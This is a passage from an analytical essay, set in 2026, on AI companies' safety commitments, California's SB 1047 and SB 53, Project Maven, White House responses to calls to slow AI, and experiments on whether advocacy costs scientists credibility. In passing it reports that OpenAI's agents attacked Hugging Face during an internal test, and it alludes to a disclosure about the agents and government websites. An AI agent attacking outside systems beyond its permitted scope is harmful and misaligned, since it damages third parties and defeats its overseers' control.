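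Some of Meta's senior staff disagree with Zuckerberg. Shengjia Zhao and Dawn Song, for example, signed the July letter. They could evidently do so without the company's endorsement, though signing may be riskier for a junior engineer.

### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk supported the call for a pause in AI development in 2023 and founded xAI the same year. His reply to Amodei in September 2026 also left his policy position unclear. He wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this falls short of endorsing Amodei's plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public.

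Withholding a model from the public would reduce misuse by outsiders but do little about Amodei's main worries, since a company could still use the model to build its successor. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a ban on releasing the models wouldn't have prevented the attack.

xAI has a risk management framework, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report and published one only the following month. New York's city council also had to subpoena the company, which is now part of SpaceX. Musk's warnings are therefore a poor guide to how much scrutiny xAI will accept.

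Sutskever and his co-founders announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with the single goal of building a safe superintelligence. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to avoid the commercial pressure of selling products. Such a company has less reason to rush a release, but outsiders have fewer chances to find faults in its models. Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it can do.

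### Where conduct has differed from words

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have loosened commitments because of competition. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which referred to a global competition for leadership in AI. Each company gave an understandable reason, but commitments offer little protection in a race if they lapse when a rival ignores them.

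Companies have also held back when no law required it, as with Meta's delay and OpenAI's decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also said that its September training pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and gave this as a reason for common standards. These decisions are evidence of restraint because the companies cited safety and gave something up. A late model isn't necessarily a sign of caution. In August, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June target, but Nolan's report doesn't attribute the delay to safety.

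When Meta postpones a model's release, it can still use the model internally. Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining delays the more capable model itself, so it does more to address the risks of internal use. But Anthropic had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and sold shares to the public in the same month, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. It had repeatedly warned investors beforehand that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

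Anthropic can shorten or end the delay at any time, just as it rewrote its promise to pause. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and Anthropic's record is a good reason to agree with him.

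## Whether researchers' advocacy has changed policy or cost them trust

AI companies can withdraw their own promises, so researchers who want lasting limits usually have to persuade a government. Some people doubt that researchers can, and others fear that trying will reduce the public's trust in them. The evidence on influence comes from a few well-documented cases, and most of the evidence on trust comes from climate science.

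### California's two bills

Researchers helped start SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill introduced by state senator Scott Wiener. One of its official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit led by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help draft and promote it. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It would have required their developers to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have allowed the state to sue them over serious harm.

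Other researchers then campaigned on both sides. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, while LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. Li argued that it would harm universities and developers of open models most. After the legislature passed the bill, more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies asked Governor Newsom to sign it, although several of those companies wanted him to veto it.

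Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people would use them, so it might miss smaller but dangerous models and give the public a false sense of security. It's hard to say how much the researchers who opposed the bill contributed to the veto, because companies, investors and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also criticised it, and Newsom had worried publicly about a chilling effect on the industry. A governor can also cite experts in support of a decision he has already made. The supporters' influence is easier to trace, because they had helped to write the bill and it passed both houses.

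On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help lead an expert group on frontier AI, with the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. His choice of Li, a prominent opponent of the bill, suggests that he respected her judgement, but it doesn't show that she had changed his mind. In its final report, in June 2025, the group took no position on any particular bill, but it favoured more transparency about safety practices, outside assessment, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

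Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January as a narrow bill on whistleblowers and public computing power. In July he added requirements to publish safety practices and report incidents, and said he was following the group's recommendations. This is the strongest link in the California case between researchers' work and the text of a law. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

The researchers who had campaigned for SB 1047 got a much weaker law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it omits the earlier bill's liability rules. Its success also depended on Congress, which had rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

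California's experts may have had unusual influence. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed the reports of 18 state AI committees and found that they emphasised benefits over risks, which they tended to discuss briefly and vaguely. The reports' concerns only partly matched those in the research literature. Migineishvili and colleagues cite an earlier finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. But a state that already wants to regulate AI has more reason to set up a committee, so the committees may not have caused the laws.

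### Project Maven and Google's pledge

Google's employees had a more direct effect in 2018, though on their employer rather than a government. The Pentagon had started Project Maven the year before to use machine learning to identify objects in drone footage, and Google was supplying some of the technology. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 1,000 academics published a letter of support. Many of the employees who signed were engineers or other staff who didn't do AI research.

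In June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Gizmodo reported that she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Days later Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons. The protest very probably caused both decisions, since no law required them and Greene gave the backlash as a reason.

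The pledge had some effect after the protest ended. That October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the security certifications it needed.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in 2024 one of them, Palantir, won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven system. The protest therefore changed who supplied the technology but not military policy. This may reassure people who worry about unelected engineers overriding a government, but many of the protesters presumably hoped for more.

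Google's staff couldn't keep what they had won. In 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, and Google fired about 50 employees after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The company dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. The staff's position was probably weaker in part because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to defence work by then, so an engineer who threatened to leave Google over military contracts had fewer places to go.

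### The White House and the calls to slow down

The calls of 2026 were for something much larger, and President Trump rejected them at once. On September 14, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This was his third such response in three days, according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). Trump also claimed that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies, but CBS News couldn't tell which rules he meant (*Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

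Vice President JD Vance accepted that AI carries risks but was suspicious of the people asking for rules. He said so many companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like a Trojan horse. Trump went further in a post, warning "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware, according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. The atomic scientists came under similar suspicion.

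Congress paid more attention to AI. At a panel he moderated in Washington on September 11, the editor Justin Hendrix said that legislators were producing bills rapidly, some in response to headlines. The headlines he read out (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*) included ones about researchers' extinction warnings, Iran's use of an Anthropic model to target American warships, and a senator's questions about the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers probably helped put AI on the agenda, but the incidents and reports of misuse might have done so without them.

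By the end of September the administration had started to act but had not accepted the case for regulation. On September 29 six companies signed an accord that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls a continuation of self-regulation. They promised to monitor their models with internal controls, set up internal teams, work with outside auditors and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a unit to coordinate federal work on AI.

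The accord gained deadlines when officials met the companies again on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim to" have the board committees meet by then. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but the accord remains non-binding.

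| What the 2026 calls asked for | What the US government had done by early December |
|---|---|
| Support for an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI (employee letter) | Opened a dialogue with China, with no agreed limits on development |
| Evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's (Amodei) | Obtained a promise that companies would hire external auditors |
| Mandatory national rules (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Agreed a voluntary accord |

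The accord is closest to Amodei's proposal on outside scrutiny. But the White House negotiated it with the companies, so it is better evidence of executives' influence than of researchers'. OpenAI's disclosure about its agents and US government websites, which came between the president's post and the accord, would also have given officials a reason to want more control even if no researcher had spoken.

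The dialogue with China is even harder to attribute to researchers' advocacy. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but they had planned their meeting before Amodei published his essay. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control and let each country alert the other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Many researchers share these sensible aims, but they don't include the means to slow development that the employees had requested.

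After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Chinese account, there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Trump said during the same trip that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which makes an international agreement on pacing unlikely while he is president.

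Politicians can also use a researcher's or executive's warning to support a policy its author didn't propose. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that society shouldn't accept a "handover" to AI and called for technology that gives people more autonomy. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared his essay and concluded that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

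### What experiments find about credibility

Scientists who avoid advocacy often fear that it will damage their reputation for impartiality, which is why people listen to them. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* describes this as a worry about long-term harm, since a campaign might succeed and still leave the public less willing to believe the next warning.

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this with an experiment in 2014. One of the researchers describes the design in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. The participants, 1,235 American adults, read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. The researchers randomly varied the post. Wilson might:

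- report recent evidence about the climate;
- describe the risks and effects of climate change;
- discuss the pros and cons of two policies;
- urge action without saying which;
- call for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants;
- call for more nuclear power plants.

Wilson lost credibility only when he called for nuclear power, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes the loss as slight. Trust in climate scientists as a whole didn't differ much between the groups. Calling for limits on coal plants, which is also a specific policy, didn't reduce his credibility, so the loss seems to have come from the policy he chose rather than from advocating a specific policy at all. Conservatives rated him as less credible than others did, whether or not he advocated anything.

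The experiment could have missed a small effect. With about 206 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's ratings usually vary). The experiment would have detected a true loss of 0.28 standard deviations about four times in five, and a smaller one less often. The result is therefore good evidence against a large penalty for most advocacy, but weak evidence that there is none. It also concerns only a single post, and someone who campaigns for years might lose credibility gradually.

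*Controversy matters*, a 2017 study from the same university, tested more topics with 2,453 American adults. The scientist discussed flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather, and either gave only information, supported an uncontroversial solution or supported a controversial one. Advocacy was associated with higher credibility in some conditions and lower credibility in one. Credibility seemed to depend a lot on the motives people saw in the scientist, especially whether they thought he wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

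Protest is a riskier form of advocacy, and it may achieve little. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, showed 2,856 Americans accounts of an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a climate protest. Contrary to their prediction, the accounts did not reduce support for oil and gas drilling. A scientist deciding whether to protest has to consider whether it will persuade anyone, as well as how it will affect her reputation.

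The clearest evidence of harm comes from the scientific journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang told a randomly chosen subset of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less than those who didn't. They were also substantially less likely to request its articles on Covid-19 vaccines when offered them, and they lost some trust in scientists in general. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly, but mostly by too little to distinguish from chance. The endorsement barely changed people's opinions of either candidate.

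*Nature*'s endorsement therefore reduced trust in the journal for almost no political gain, and it also reduced trust in scientists who had endorsed nobody. AI companies and their executives now spend heavily on candidates. If voters react to this spending the same way, a company's donations could reduce trust in its researchers, even if they had no say in the donations.

### What people say they want

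Viktoria Cologna and colleagues found that a narrow majority of people want scientists to be more involved in making policy. They surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025). While 83 per cent thought that scientists should communicate with the public, 52 per cent wanted them to be more involved in policymaking, and 23 per cent said that they should not advocate particular policies. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5.

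An earlier study led by Cologna, which a colleague describes in Scientific American, surveyed about 900 people in the United States and Germany specifically about climate scientists. Most respondents in both countries wanted climate scientists to be more politically engaged than they already were. People answering such questions are probably imagining advocacy they would agree with, which may be why scientists can lose credibility over nuclear power even though people support their advocacy in general.

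Far fewer people trust the institutions that manage AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. The 1,013 American AI experts it surveyed between August and October were almost as sceptical, at 55 and 53 per cent.

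People who distrust companies and the government equally have a reason to want information from someone who belongs to neither, even if they don't want researchers to take over. Universities seem well placed to supply it. In a 17-country survey led by Nicole Gillespie at the University of Queensland and published in 2023, 76 to 82 per cent of people had confidence in their universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop and govern AI in the public interest. About a third had little or no confidence in governments and commercial organisations.

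In Pew's survey of AI experts, 60 per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Experts in industry may have better grounds for confidence because they know the companies well, or they may have chosen to work there because they already trusted them. Either way, a legislature that hears only from company researchers will get a more favourable picture of companies than one that also hears from academics.

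In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers and found high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries and Facebook. Most respondents strongly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military work, such as logistics. Anthropic drew a similar line in 2026. The November 2026 survey on slowing AI shows what policies many researchers would recommend, but not how many consider recommending policy part of their job.

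All of the public surveys predate the incidents of summer 2026. Those incidents could have further reduced trust in companies, increased trust in researchers who had warned of something similar, or reduced trust in researchers who had built the systems.

### How far the climate findings apply to AI researchers

The fictional scientist in Kotcher's study didn't work for an oil company. If he had, readers would have wondered whether his employer stood to gain from his advocacy, as they may wonder about an Anthropic researcher who asks for a law. The finding that advocacy does little harm therefore applies best to academics without industry money, and less well to people who own shares in a frontier AI developer.

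An employee who argues against her own interest might gain credibility. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, people found a convicted criminal unpersuasive when he argued for weaker law enforcement, but much more persuasive when he argued for stronger enforcement. An engineer who asks for limits on her employer may benefit in the same way, but only if the audience thinks the limits would hurt the company. Vance, for example, thought that companies asking for regulation stood to gain from it.

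A policy's popularity should matter for AI too. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. A researcher who asks for safety testing is therefore probably closer to Wilson on coal plants than to Wilson on nuclear power, but that may not be true of one who asks for a ban on training new models.

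Wilson also spoke without anyone contradicting him. Most climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, but a Californian who followed the debate over SB 1047 would have heard Hinton and LeCun take opposite sides. Such public disagreement could reduce trust in both, or lead people to believe whichever expert they already agreed with, but none of these experiments tested its effects.

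Party politics may be less of a problem for AI researchers, at least for now. Opinion on AI doesn't divide neatly by party. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were both due to attend the same Washington meeting on controlling AI in September 2026. Trump's attack on Amodei could change that if his supporters start to see safety rules as his opponents' cause. Zhang's results suggest that researchers would then lose trust mainly among Trump's supporters.

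*Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, points out that scientists who advocate can also lose the confidence of their colleagues, who may doubt their ability to produce objective work. AI researchers have to consider their current and future employers as well. These risks could keep researchers quiet even if the public wouldn't hold advocacy against them.

A fairly simple experiment could fill the largest gap in the evidence. Researchers could show people the same statement about AI policy and vary only whether its author works for a university, a government institute or a frontier developer, and whether the policy would help or hurt that employer. If the employer made little difference to people's trust, the climate findings would be a much better guide to AI.
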